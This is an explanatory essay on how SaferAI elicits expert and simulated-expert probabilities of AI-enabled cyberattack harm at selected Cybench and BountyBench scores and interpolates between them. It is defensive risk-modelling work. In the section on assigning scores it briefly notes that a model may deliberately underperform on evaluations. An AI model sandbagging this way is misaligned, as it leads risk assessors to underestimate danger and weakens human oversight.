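# Eliciting probabilities of harm at selected benchmark scores and interpolating between them

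## What does it mean to ask for a probability of harm at a given benchmark score?

Some estimates of the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) rest on asking experts how likely a particular harmful event would be if an AI model could achieve a given score on a test. Experts answer for a handful of scores, and analysts use a rule or a fitted curve to estimate the probabilities for scores in between. The result relates the chance of harm, which laboratories mostly cannot measure, to the test scores they routinely collect. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published several detailed applications in 2025, all about cyberattacks.

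A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to test AI models, and a model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it solved. Someone deciding whether to release a model, or what to require of its developer, needs to know how likely harm is and how large it would be, which the score doesn't measure. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study from SaferAI, describes capabilities as indicators of risk rather than measures of it.

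The gap between a benchmark score and real-world risk can be wide. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adjusts refusal rates, the share of harmful requests that a model declines, for how common each kind of request is in real use. For Claude 3 Haiku, there were order-of-magnitude differences in estimated exposure even where refusal rates were similar. Refusal rates measure safety and hacking tests measure capability, but neither measures who is trying to do what, or how often.

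### Two cyber benchmarks

Most of the worked examples use Cybench (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 40 tasks from four "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams look for a weakness in a prepared system and use it to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. An AI model gets 1 for a task if it finds the flag and 0 if it does not. Each task also has a First Solve Time (FST), the time the fastest human team needed, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. FST tracked difficulty for AI models fairly well in the original tests. Without hints, none of the eight 2024 models solved a task with an FST above 11 minutes, while most attempts at tasks at or below 11 minutes succeeded. FST is still a noisy measure, since a tedious task can take a long time without being hard. Zhang and colleagues consider well-chosen competition tasks good proxies for real hacking, but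 note that each task typically exercises a single skill in isolation, while a real attack may chain many together.

*BountyBench*, by Zhang, Ji and colleagues, is closer to work on real software. It contains 40 flaws from 25 real systems, whose owners had paid outsiders between $10 and $30,485 for reporting each one. AI models have to detect, exploit or patch the flaws. The benchmark has no equivalent of FST that ranks its tasks reliably, so analysts have to order them by other means.

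SaferAI's researchers look for benchmarks that the best models have not yet mastered, because a test that every strong model passes cannot distinguish between them. But Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that evaluations meant to stay difficult for years are "saturated in months".

### A risk model in four numbers

A risk model breaks a harmful outcome into numbers that people can estimate one at a time. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use four kinds: how many attackers there are, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. Each such number is a risk factor. Multiplied together they give expected damage per year:

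expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In the pilot's scenario, a criminal group sends deceptive messages to staff at a large company, installs malware on its systems, and then steals data or money or collects a ransom. To succeed, the group must get in, get the malware to work, and achieve its final aim. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success at the malware step at 25% for a group without AI. The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 groups each make 5 attempts a year, with a 40% chance of getting in, a 25% chance of getting the malware to work, and a 40% chance of achieving the final aim. An attempt then succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.04, so the 500 attempts yield 20 successes on average. At $2 million of damage per success, the expected damage is $40 million a year.

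Those values are the baseline, when attackers get no useful help from AI. Uplift is the change in a risk factor from its baseline once attackers have a given AI model. If a model raised the malware step from 25% to 50% and changed nothing else, expected damage would double to $80 million. Expected damage would also roughly double if the model raised each of the four main factors by a fifth, since 1.2 to the fourth power is about 2.07. Modest errors in estimating the factors compound in the same way when the estimates are all too high or all too low.

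### The quantity the experts estimate

For a single step of the attack, the experts' target is a function:

p(s) = P(E | s, c)

Here E is the event, such as the malware step succeeding, s is the capability of the AI model, and c is everything the question holds fixed: the attacker, the target, the attacker's access to the model, and the period. If c changes, the curve changes. For example, the same model would help a hobbyist and a state intelligence service by different amounts, and how much it helped a gang would depend on whether the target was a small firm or a large one.

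An attacker has to get access to a capable model before using it, either by getting round a company's safeguards or by running a copy whose parameters are available. The pilot split the chance of success into the probability of having access and the probability of succeeding given access, and asked only about the second. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of nine attack scenarios, also assumes complete access to the model's dangerous capabilities. So a well-guarded model can have a high p(s) but a low chance of causing harm, if few attackers can get access to those capabilities.

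The period specified in a question also determines which defences the estimate assumes. SaferAI also puts its questions to simulated experts, which are language models prompted to answer as experts with described backgrounds. The instructions set the date at June 2025, even for capabilities that did not exist then. Such an estimate therefore pairs a future attacker's tool with roughly present-day defences. It doesn't address whether defenders would have improved by the time such a model arrived, which is probably an important question.

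When an attack has several steps, each gets its own function, conditional on the step before:

pᵢ(s) = P(step i succeeds | step i−1 succeeded, s, c)

Multiplying the probabilities that each step succeeds, given that the previous step did, gives the probability that the whole attack succeeds. Conditioning on the previous step is enough because the model treats every step as necessary, so if step i−1 succeeded, all earlier steps must have succeeded too. The experts estimate quantities instead of probabilities for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage, but these estimates also depend on the benchmark score s.

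The left-hand end of the curve is the baseline, which the nine-scenario study defines as a world in which any AI the attackers have could not solve even the easiest benchmark task used in the questions. Murray and colleagues defend this reading by noting that most of their baseline statistics predate wide use of AI by attackers, and that GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024. That score is above zero, so the baseline may already include a little AI assistance.

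Conditioning on s also separates an expert's view of the consequences from their expectations about AI progress. Ordinary forecasts of harm combine the two. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts in repeated rounds, asked for the probability of different severities of harm over five years, without specifying a benchmark result. With everything else held fixed, an answer to that kind of question is a weighted average, Σ P(s) p(s), where P(s) is the chance that capability reaches level s. Two experts could agree on that average even if one expected fast progress with mild effects and the other expected slow progress with severe effects. Asking each for p(s) alone would show that they disagree about the effects.

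### Why experts, and why only a few points

No record exists of attacks sorted by the AI model that the attackers used, so analysts cannot measure p(s) directly. Attackers publish little and usually reveal only successes, but calculating a success rate requires the failures too. Victims keep quiet to protect their reputations and can report only the attacks they noticed. Murray and colleagues observe in their methodology that even with better records, it would be hard to attribute a change in attacks to one level of capability, because AI capability and the threat statistics are both changing. There are also no attacks to record for a capability that no model has yet.

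Uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without AI assistance, come closer to measuring p(s) than benchmarks do, but they are expensive and each covers only the model tested. The remaining option is expert elicitation, in which specialists answer structured questions to provide numbers where data are missing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used it to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants.

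The main reason for asking about selected points instead of the whole curve is that elicitation is slow. One ransomware model in the nine-scenario study had ten risk factors and five benchmark tasks for each, so every expert had to give 50 estimates per round, each with a range and a written reason. Asking about all 40 tasks of a benchmark would have required 400. There is also a psychological reason, which I think matters more than these numbers suggest. Specialists can picture how an AI that solves a particular task might help a criminal, but they have much less to go on when asked to sketch a continuous function.

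### The standard question

A capability anchor is a benchmark result at which experts give an estimate. The pilot's anchors were five Cybench tasks, ranging from It Has Begun (FST of 7 minutes) to Frog WAF (330 minutes). For each task, Murray and colleagues asked how likely the criminal group was to succeed in creating malware with a language model, "assuming that this specific task is the hardest task that the LLM can solve". The later methodology uses the same form of question and specifies that the group has full access to a "theoretical" model.

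In the methodology, a model "can solve" a task if it solves that task more than nine times out of ten, also solves the easier tasks, and mostly fails or makes mistakes on anything harder. For example, a question about a model that can solve Unbreakable, a Cybench task with an FST of 123 minutes, literally refers to a model whose reliable ability stops at that task. The answer does not automatically hold for a stronger model that falls just short of the next anchor, at 244 minutes. Estimates for such intermediate models come from the interpolated curve.

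The convention is stricter than ordinary benchmark reporting. Cybench's public leaderboard lists the most difficult task each model has solved, but one success is weaker evidence than nine successes in ten attempts, so matching real scores to anchors requires care.

Murray and colleagues also encourage experts to infer what else a model could do if it had reached this level, instead of asking whether the exact skill in the task would help an attacker. This makes the question usable for steps that no benchmark task resembles, such as deceiving an employee. But it also makes the answers depend heavily on each expert's own view of how abilities go together, so two experts can agree on what the question says and still imagine models with quite different abilities. Experts can also misread the question, and the pilot's organisers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood what they were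 estimating.

### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI's studies collect the answers with the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, set out the steps:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the question and makes a private first estimate.
2. Discuss: the experts see one another's estimates and, with a facilitator, compare evidence and clear up differences in how they read the question.
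3. Estimate: each expert makes a second private estimate, which may be the same as the first.
4. Aggregate: the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

The discussion does not aim at consensus. An expert who remains unconvinced keeps a dissenting number, and that number enters the final result.

For every risk factor at every anchor, the methodology asks for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence, between 50% and 100%, that the range contains the truth. The extremes come first to reduce anchoring bias, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a number the person has just seen. (Despite the name, it has nothing to do with capability anchors.)

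Asking experts how confident they are in a range of probabilities is defensible if p(s) is a rate. SaferAI treats it as one and tells its simulated experts to estimate the average success rate across many attempts by attackers of varying skill against targets with varying defences. An expert can sensibly be 80% sure that such a rate lies between 30% and 50%. For one-off events, Hemming and colleagues recommend dropping the confidence question because the answer may look like a probability about a probability.

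*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) provides evidence that the protocol improves judgment. In its case study from natural resource management, pooled group estimates almost always beat those of individuals, and discussion improved them further. The researchers could score those answers, but nobody can yet score estimates of p(s) at a future capability.

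The final curve depends on the analysts' choices as well as the experts' beliefs. Analysts must pick a capability axis, the scale on which the anchors are placed, which could be percentage score, task rank or human solving time. They must also decide how many anchors to use, where to put them, whether to present each one as a hypothetical result or as the score of an actual model, and what rule or curve to use for the values in between.

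## What have experts been asked, and what did they answer?

SaferAI has twice asked human experts for estimates at a series of capability anchors. Its March 2025 pilot covered one step of one attack. Its nine-scenario study, from December 2025, covered whole attacks, with human experts for one scenario and simulated experts for the other eight. In both studies the human experts mostly expected more harm from more capable models, but they disagreed widely about how much more.

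### The Cybench pilot

Murray and colleagues ran the pilot as a two-hour online workshop. They invited twenty specialists in cybersecurity and AI from think tanks, universities, research laboratories and government, and nine attended. Two had to leave after the first hour and two others misread the question, which left five complete sets of answers.

The experts knew the 25% baseline for the malware step from the start. They worked through the five Cybench tasks from easiest to hardest, with 15 minutes for each: seven and a half to read a description and enter a private estimate, five to discuss it in a small group, and two and a half to enter a final estimate. The organisers had chosen tasks that involve attack rather than defence, are relevant to malware, and cover most of Cybench's range of difficulty. Only four of the benchmark's 40 tasks have a longer FST than the hardest task chosen.

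From the answers, Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model that had mastered Cybench would raise it to 40–65%. In government tests, two of the models of the time, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reliably solved most tasks with FSTs of up to 32 minutes. No expert gave an estimate for 32 minutes, so the 30–35% figure depends on the curve the organisers drew between the anchors at 7 and 42 minutes.

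The table below gives the mean final estimate at each anchor, recalculated from the individual answers in the pilot's appendix. The means use only the answers of the five experts who responded at every anchor. Three were in one discussion group (A) and two in the other (B).

| Hardest task the model can solve | FST (minutes) | Group A mean | Group B mean | Mean of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
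| It Has Begun | 7 | 28.0% | 25.5% | 27.0% |
| Network Tools | 42 | 41.7% | 27.5% | 36.0% |
| Unbreakable | 123 | 39.0% | 30.0% | 35.4% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 | 58.3% | 33.0% | 48.2% |
| Frog WAF | 330 | 71.7% | 38.0% | 58.2% |

The overall mean dips slightly at Unbreakable, whose FST some experts thought overstated its difficulty. The spread in the last row is more important. The five final answers at Frog WAF were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%, all outside the reported range of 40–65%. That range describes uncertainty about the average of the two groups, and no expert's answer was near that average. The mean also depends on how many experts from each group stayed to the end. With two experts in group A and three in group B, and the same group averages, the mean would have been about 51% instead of 58%.

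### Why the two groups disagreed

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so an AI model that solves hard technical problems would supply much of what they lack. Its members also thought the harder tasks came close to the complications of real malware development. For the easiest task, two members argued that the attackers probably already had the necessary skills, and those two barely changed their estimates from the baseline.

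Group B saw competition tasks as isolated puzzles, whereas real malware development involves many connected problems at once. The group therefore thought an AI that solves the puzzles would improve the overall success rate only a little. It also thought that few people can use language models skilfully. One member said they could not solve the fourth task within four hours, but still put the chance of success at only 33% because building tools around a language model is hard.

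The split may partly reflect who talked to whom. It doesn't simply reflect who works where, because the organisers had separated colleagues from the same employer and put people from the public and private sectors in each group. In the appendix, which also lists early answers from the two experts who left, the private estimates for the easiest task show no clear split before either group had discussed any of the five tasks. Group A's estimates ranged from 27% to 35%, and group B's were 25%, 25.5% and 75%, though the expert who wrote 75% came down to 30% after the discussion. This is weak evidence, because an easy task leaves little room for disagreement. But at the fourth task, discussion widened the gap between the group averages from 18 percentage points to 25, mainly because one member of group A went from 40% to 55%. At the last task, a member of group B wrote that the discussion had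 led them to think less about how hard the task was and more about how closely it resembled a real network.

Murray and colleagues suggest treating group B's answers as a conservative lower bound. That seems to give too much weight to two people who agreed after a few minutes' conversation. Comparing the two groups is still useful because it shows how much the choice between their answers affects the estimated damage. If nothing else in the risk model changed, expected damage at the hardest anchor would be 2.9 times the baseline on group A's average and 1.5 times on group B's.

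Some of the disagreement arose because the question left details open. During the workshop, experts asked how good the target's defences were, how well the criminals could use a language model, how long they had, and whether the AI could solve the task reliably or had managed it once. The organisers noticed that people were assuming different answers. SaferAI later addressed the last point by requiring a model to succeed more than nine times out of ten, but this doesn't address the main dispute about what success at a benchmark task implies about real attacks. Murray and colleagues doubt that more competition tasks would help with that, and recommend tests closer to real use, such as uplift studies.

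### A human panel for a whole attack

For the nine-scenario study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. All nine worked on the same scenario, in which a criminal group of about ten people with roughly $1 million to spend breaks into a firm with 75 to 250 employees, steals and encrypts its data, and demands a ransom.

The ten risk factors included the number of such groups, the number of attacks each attempts in a year, the chance of success at several steps, the size of the ransom and the cost of recovery. Each factor had five anchors, taken from whichever benchmark seemed more relevant, Cybench or BountyBench. The researchers skipped any step at which attackers without AI already succeed at least 85% of the time. Skipping these steps matters little because AI could multiply the success rate of each by at most 1/0.85, or about 1.18.

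Each expert gave the IDEA protocol's four numbers (lowest, highest, best guess and confidence) at every anchor, which came to 200 numbers per expert in the first round alone. They did this in their own time, then met online for a discussion led by superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting), and afterwards revised their estimates. The work was evidently tiring, since they left about 13% of the spaces for written reasons blank.

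*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), a later study, reports some of the panel's answers. At the hardest anchor, the median final estimates were 30 criminal groups, against a baseline of 10, and 400 attempts per group per year, against a baseline of 200. Multiplying those medians gives roughly 12,000 attempts a year instead of 2,000, before any change in how often attempts succeed. The median first-round estimate of the ransom rose much less, from $550,000 at the easiest anchor to $750,000 at the hardest.

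First-round averages for the two counts were higher than these medians, at 52 groups and 524 attempts, probably because a few experts gave very large numbers. Even at the easiest anchor, the average was 22 groups, more than double the baseline. The pilot's experts had added only two percentage points at their easiest anchor, so whether a weak model matters seems to depend a good deal on the risk factor.

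The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. As the benchmark tasks got harder, their disagreement about quantities grew, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed roughly constant. Murray and colleagues point out that the scales could explain this. A probability can't exceed 1, which limits how far apart two high estimates can be, but one expert can expect 20 attackers and another 200. So the smaller, steadier disagreement about probabilities is not good evidence that the experts understood the steps estimated as probabilities better than those estimated as quantities.

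Other patterns in the answers bear on how far to trust the estimates. Estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench tasks than with Cybench tasks. BountyBench may be more relevant to the factors it informed, or the five tasks chosen from it may span a wider range of difficulty, but the study's data can't separate these explanations. The researchers also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group average gave wider ranges, as people who take disagreement seriously might be expected to. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ran from 0.08 to 0.8, so for some experts the width of the range was almost unrelated to how far their estimates were from the average. Some answers were odd, including an estimate that was a third of the baseline the expert had been shown and one expert's identical answers at all five anchors for a risk factor.

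The written reasons suggest that the dispute from the pilot continued. Lorenz and Fritz used a language model to classify the reasons, and about 17% of those written by humans discussed whether the benchmark task was relevant to the step in question. A quarter mentioned a technical limit on what AI could add, and two-thirds expressed substantial uncertainty.

### Simulated experts for the other scenarios

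SaferAI could not find or pay enough specialists to repeat this exercise for eight more scenarios, so it used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, with five descriptions of cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds and skills. For each anchor, SaferAI prompted the model to work out what solving the benchmark task involves and what an AI with that ability could do for an attacker. The model then made an estimate, examined the range around it and what the numbers would imply in practice, and gave a final answer. SaferAI ran only one round because a second had not improved the estimates in trials. A human cybersecurity expert then checked all the values for implausible ones.

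Murray and colleagues summarise the results at two levels of capability, a lower one representing the best AI of late 2025 and an upper one representing a model that can reliably do every task in both benchmarks. At the lower level, expected damage exceeded the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it was higher still at the upper level. The largest increase at the lower level was for amateur criminals who deceive businesses by email. The simulated experts' reasons for this included help with writing personalised messages and gathering information about the targets. More skilled attackers did not consistently gain more or less than unskilled ones. No single one of the four main factors (attackers, attempts, success and damage) accounted for most of the increase across scenarios.

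The two exceptions were espionage by leading state agencies and ransomware attacks on large firms, where expected damage fell below the baseline at the lower capability level. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But the fall also came partly from the shape of the ranges. The baselines were often lopsided, with a small chance of very large values, and the simulated experts tended to replace them with narrow, symmetrical ranges.

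An invented example shows how this lowers the estimate. Suppose that a baseline quantity has a best guess of 10, a minimum of 5 and a maximum of 50. For the distribution that SaferAI fits to quantities, the mean is

(minimum + 4 × best guess + maximum) / 6

which here is (5 + 40 + 50) / 6, or about 15.8. If a simulated expert raises the best guess to 12 but gives a minimum of 8 and a maximum of 16, the mean becomes (8 + 48 + 16) / 6 = 12. The best guess has gone up and the estimated risk has gone down. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact results for decisions, and this is one good reason to follow the advice.

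### Do simulated experts answer as human experts do?

In SaferAI's methodology, Murray and colleagues report several tests of the language model used to simulate experts. The model could broadly identify, from task descriptions, which Cybench tasks had long first solve times. Its estimates of harm generally rose with benchmark difficulty and moved in the expected direction when the researchers made the attackers more capable or the defences stronger. When the researchers described the same AI models once by their Cybench results and once by their BountyBench results, the two sets of uplift estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. A forecaster could pass all of these tests and still badly misjudge how much harm a given model would do.

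The comparison with human experts is more informative, but it covers only the ransomware scenario with the smaller firm. The simulated probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15%. The simulated estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps multiply through the risk model, so in some cases Murray and colleagues calculated an increase in total damage more than ten times as large from the human answers as from the simulated ones. If the human panel was nearer the truth, the simulated estimates for the other eight scenarios probably understate the damage. Simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, and they sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task.

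Lorenz and Fritz repeated both elicitations with two other language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. (Fritz also co-wrote the nine-scenario study.) Both SaferAI studies came out after the models' training data ends, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Each simulated panel had five members and two rounds, and another copy of the model summarised the first round for the second.

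On the pilot's five tasks, estimates from GPT-5.1's panel differed from group A's by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.1's panel differed from group A's by 12.8 points and were generally higher. SaferAI's own simulated experts, built on a different model, had given estimates closer to those of the more cautious human experts. The choice of language model seems to largely determine which human experts the simulated estimates resemble.

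The ransomware scenario gives the same impression. At the hardest anchor, the human panel's median was 30 criminal groups, GPT-5.1's was 27, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 175. The figures for attempts per group were 400, 310 and 900, in the same order. So the low estimates of quantities that SaferAI found are not typical of language models in general. Both simulated panels gave much the same reasons for thinking that the number of attackers can't grow without limit, including law enforcement and a saturated criminal market, but their limits were more than six times apart. Participants in the human pilot also listed similar considerations but disagreed about how much weight to give them.

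Giving the language model different expert profiles changed its answers less than switching to a different model did. In the first round, two profiles on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points per risk factor, while the same profile on two different models differed by 4.8. After the second round, these differences were 0.5 and 4.4. Five profiles on one model are therefore much closer to one opinion than to five, and the narrow spread of their answers is weak evidence of how uncertain the quantity is.

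Lorenz and Fritz also traced one large gap to the wording of the question. The briefing on ransoms said that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment is $550,000. The human experts took $550,000 as their starting point. Four of the five members of each simulated panel multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000, which is the average over all successful attacks, including those where the victim pays nothing. When the researchers reworded the question, the simulated panels also started near $550,000, and GPT-5.1's estimates stayed within 6% of the human median at every anchor. Starting from $165,000 instead of $550,000 lowers an estimate by 70%, which is also the largest gap that SaferAI reported for quantities. The match may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to check that everyone answered the same question before treating such gaps as differences of opinion.

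The second round made this error worse. One member of the Claude Opus 4.1 panel had read the question as intended and answered $575,000. After the summary described one estimate as notably higher than the rest, that member's estimate dropped to $275,000. Discussion apparently corrected a misreading by the pilot expert who began at 75%, but it can also spread a misreading that most of the panel shares.

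Simulated panels do well on questions where their predictions can be checked. Given the published scores of other AI systems, the panels built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 predicted a missing system's score on three cyber benchmarks with average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. This tests only predictions of benchmark scores, though, and the hard part of estimating p(s) is getting from a benchmark score to a probability of harm. On the benchmark with the most tasks, the largest error came when the missing system was better than every system the panel had seen, as is the case in questions about future capability.

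The main attraction of using a language model instead of a human panel is that it saves time and money. Running the whole ransomware elicitation with GPT-5.1 took about 11 minutes and cost about $11, whereas a human panel takes weeks or months of part-time work.

### Biology and loss of control

SaferAI intends its methodology to also cover biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI systems, but it has done most of its testing on cyber risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends the same kind of elicitation for biological risk and explains why it would be harder. Cyber experts can check their judgment against decades of recorded break-ins and known software flaws, but there is no comparable record of biological attacks, so experts have to reason about events that have never happened. The paper therefore recommends that panels include specialists in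 biological weapons and in defence against them, alongside the biosecurity experts who would interpret the benchmark scores. It especially emphasizes training participants to judge their own uncertainty.

The closest work in biology estimates risk for separate AI capabilities rather than for successive scores on one benchmark. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute describes thirteen such capability scenarios, but they don't lie along a single scale, so we can't interpolate between them.

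For loss of control, SaferAI's researchers are pursuing a more qualitative approach. Even for misuse, using anchors is far from standard practice. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling. The paper, which several SaferAI researchers co-wrote, lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from specialists as an unsolved problem.

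## How is an AI model's score assigned to one of the anchors?

Experts give their estimates for anchors, so to estimate the damage a particular model could do, an analyst first has to decide which anchor its benchmark score has reached. All the results about the AI of late 2025 in SaferAI's nine-scenario study depend on this step. The rule Murray and colleagues use leaves out some of what a model can do, and it treated the human and simulated experts differently.

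### One state per anchor

SaferAI builds each risk model as a Bayesian network. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends these networks for AI risk management and defines them as graphical models that use probabilities to represent relationships among variables. An arrow runs from each variable to the variables whose probabilities depend on it.

Capability on a benchmark is a variable with no arrows leading into it. It can take only a few values, called anchor states, each representing the hardest benchmark task that the AI model can complete. Every risk factor that depends on the benchmark has a separate probability distribution for each state. To get results for a particular model, the analyst gives one state a probability of 100% and the others 0%. A computer then draws values for these risk factors from the distributions for that state.

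The scenario about ransomware attacks on smaller firms has two capability variables. Five of its ten risk factors, including the number of criminal groups and the chance of breaking in, depend on BountyBench. The other five, including the ransom and the cost of recovery, depend on Cybench. The human experts gave estimates for five tasks from each benchmark, and the simulated experts gave estimates for ten from each. If every factor had depended on both benchmarks, the human experts would have faced 25 combinations of anchors for each factor instead of five anchors. But because five factors share each variable, one wrong state shifts all five at once.

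### Why real results rarely match a state

A state describes a model that solves the anchor task and every easier task but no harder ones. A benchmark of 40 tasks allows 2⁴⁰ patterns of success and failure, about a trillion, and in only 41 of them is every solved task easier than every failed one.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which SaferAI treated as the best available model on Cybench, did not fit the pattern, because it failed many medium tasks while solving some hard ones. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports its results in three groups by FST. From these, Murray and colleagues take success rates of about 99% on tasks under 21 minutes, 50% on tasks of 21 to 90 minutes, and 14% on longer tasks.

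The software around a model can also change its state. BountyBench's Detect tasks ask an AI agent (a model with tools that let it act) to find a flaw without being told what it is. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 solved 12.5% of these tasks in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding program, and none in the researchers' own set-up. The agents' ranking also depended on the type of task. When the task described a flaw and asked the agent to exploit it, a custom agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 67.5% and o3 in Codex CLI solved 47.5%. But the Claude agent solved only 5% of the Detect tasks.

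Some scores also understate what an attacker could get from a model. In the BountyBench tests, o3 in Codex CLI refused on safety grounds 14.1% of the time, but SaferAI's risk models assume that attackers have bypassed any safeguards. Murray and colleagues warn in their methodology that testers may fail to elicit a model's full ability, or that the model may deliberately underperform. Either would cause every risk model that uses the score to underestimate risk.

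Developers often publish only a model's overall percentage or a few group averages, not which tasks it solved. Murray and colleagues therefore use a different procedure for each of the two benchmarks.

### BountyBench: adding up the ranks

For BountyBench, SaferAI had results for each task but no reliable measure of difficulty. Its researchers had a language model rank the tasks in four ways: by scoring their difficulty, by estimating how long a human would need, by repeatedly removing the easiest remaining task, and by repeatedly removing the hardest. They merged the four rankings into one list, numbered from 1 (easiest) to 47, and checked part of it against a cybersecurity expert's ranking.

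The best agent they knew of was o3 in Codex CLI, which had solved the Detect tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. They converted this result into a state as follows:

1. Add the ranks of the solved tasks: 3 + 5 + 29 + 35 + 41 = 113.
2. Starting from task 1, add up consecutive ranks for as long as the total stays at or below 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would make 120.
3. Treat the last task in that run, number 14, as the hardest the agent can solve.
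4. If the experts gave no estimate for that task, round down to the hardest anchor below it.

If the ranks of the solved tasks add up to S, the agent's place is the largest whole number m for which m(m + 1)/2 ≤ S.

If a model solves only tasks 1 to m, this procedure gives m, as would counting the solved tasks or taking the rank of the hardest one. The three rules give different results only when a model solves a task but fails an easier one, and here the differences are large. The table uses the ranks from SaferAI's table of anchors.

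| Rule | Place on the list of 47 | Anchor for the simulated experts | Anchor for the human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the solved tasks | 5 | agentscope (3) | agentscope (3) |
| Add the ranks | 14 | paddle (14) | agentscope (3) |
| Take the hardest solved task | 41 | curl (40) | mlflow0 (31) |

Adding the ranks of the solved tasks is a compromise between counting them, which gives no extra credit for hard tasks, and taking only the hardest one, which ignores every failure below it. But the rule treats ranks as points, so solving task 41 counts for more than solving all of the first eight tasks, whose ranks add up to 36. Murray and colleagues call the procedure imperfect and give no evidence for weighting tasks this way.

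A single failure could also have changed the result. If the agent had failed any one of its three harder tasks, its place would have fallen to 11 or 12, and the next anchor down for both panels would have been agentscope, at 3. Agents had up to three attempts at each task, which Murray and colleagues acknowledge slightly overstates their ability. But the public results did not yet cover newer models, so the estimate may have been too low for the best AI of the time.

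Seven of the 47 tasks on SaferAI's list are not among the 40 for which Zhang and colleagues report results. One of the seven is number 14, paddle, so SaferAI placed the agent at a task for which the agent had no published result. The rule also effectively counts the missing tasks as failures.

### Is librechat 13th or 16th?

The simulated experts had given estimates for paddle, so their state needed no rounding. The human experts had not, so Murray and colleagues assigned the agent to the human panel's librechat anchor, explaining that librechat ranks 13th, just below 14. However, their table of anchors ranks librechat 16th.

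The full list supports the table. It contains five flaws in LibreChat, a chat program, and the table describes the one ranked 16th. Another is ranked 13th. If the anchor is ranked 13th, rounding down from 14 gives librechat, as published. If it is ranked 16th, librechat is too hard, and rounding down gives agentscope, the easiest of the human panel's five BountyBench anchors. The five risk factors that depend on BountyBench would then take the values that the experts gave for the weakest model they considered.

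The published assignment may still be right, but for a different reason. Without the seven entries that lack published results, the agent's five solved tasks rank 2, 4, 25, 30 and 36, which add up to 97. The ranks from 1 to 13 add up to 91 and those from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the agent's place is 13. The librechat task that ranks 16th on the longer list ranks 13th on this one. The number 13 in the text may come from a ranking of the original 40 tasks, or someone may have confused two LibreChat flaws. For the same agent, the choice of list determines whether the human panel's state is its lowest or its second lowest.

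### Cybench: from 55% to an 11-minute task

Cybench's tasks can already be ranked by FST, but Anthropic had not published which ones Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved. The model scored 55% on 37 tasks, or about 20 solved. SaferAI's list has 42 tasks, because the benchmark's online repository includes two more than the original paper. Murray and colleagues assumed that the model would have failed the five tasks it did not attempt, which lowers its score to 20 out of 42, about 48%. They then assumed that it could solve the easiest 48% of the list. The hardest task in that group is task 20, RPGO, which has an FST of 45 minutes.

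Neither panel had an anchor at RPGO, so the same score was assigned to each panel's next anchor down. This was Labyrinth Linguist (task 19, FST 43 minutes), just below RPGO, for the simulated experts and Primary Knowledge (task 11, FST 11 minutes) for the human experts.

Murray and colleagues also tried two methods based on the results by difficulty. The first used only the tasks under 21 minutes, which the model solved almost every time, and gave Primary Knowledge for both panels. The second also credited the model with the easier half of the medium tasks, and gave RPGO again for the simulated experts. The paper describes the three methods as almost perfectly consistent. They do agree for the human panel, but this is weak support, because every position from task 11 to task 23 rounds down to Primary Knowledge. For the simulated experts, one method gives Primary Knowledge, an 11-minute anchor,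 while the other two give RPGO, a 43-minute anchor.

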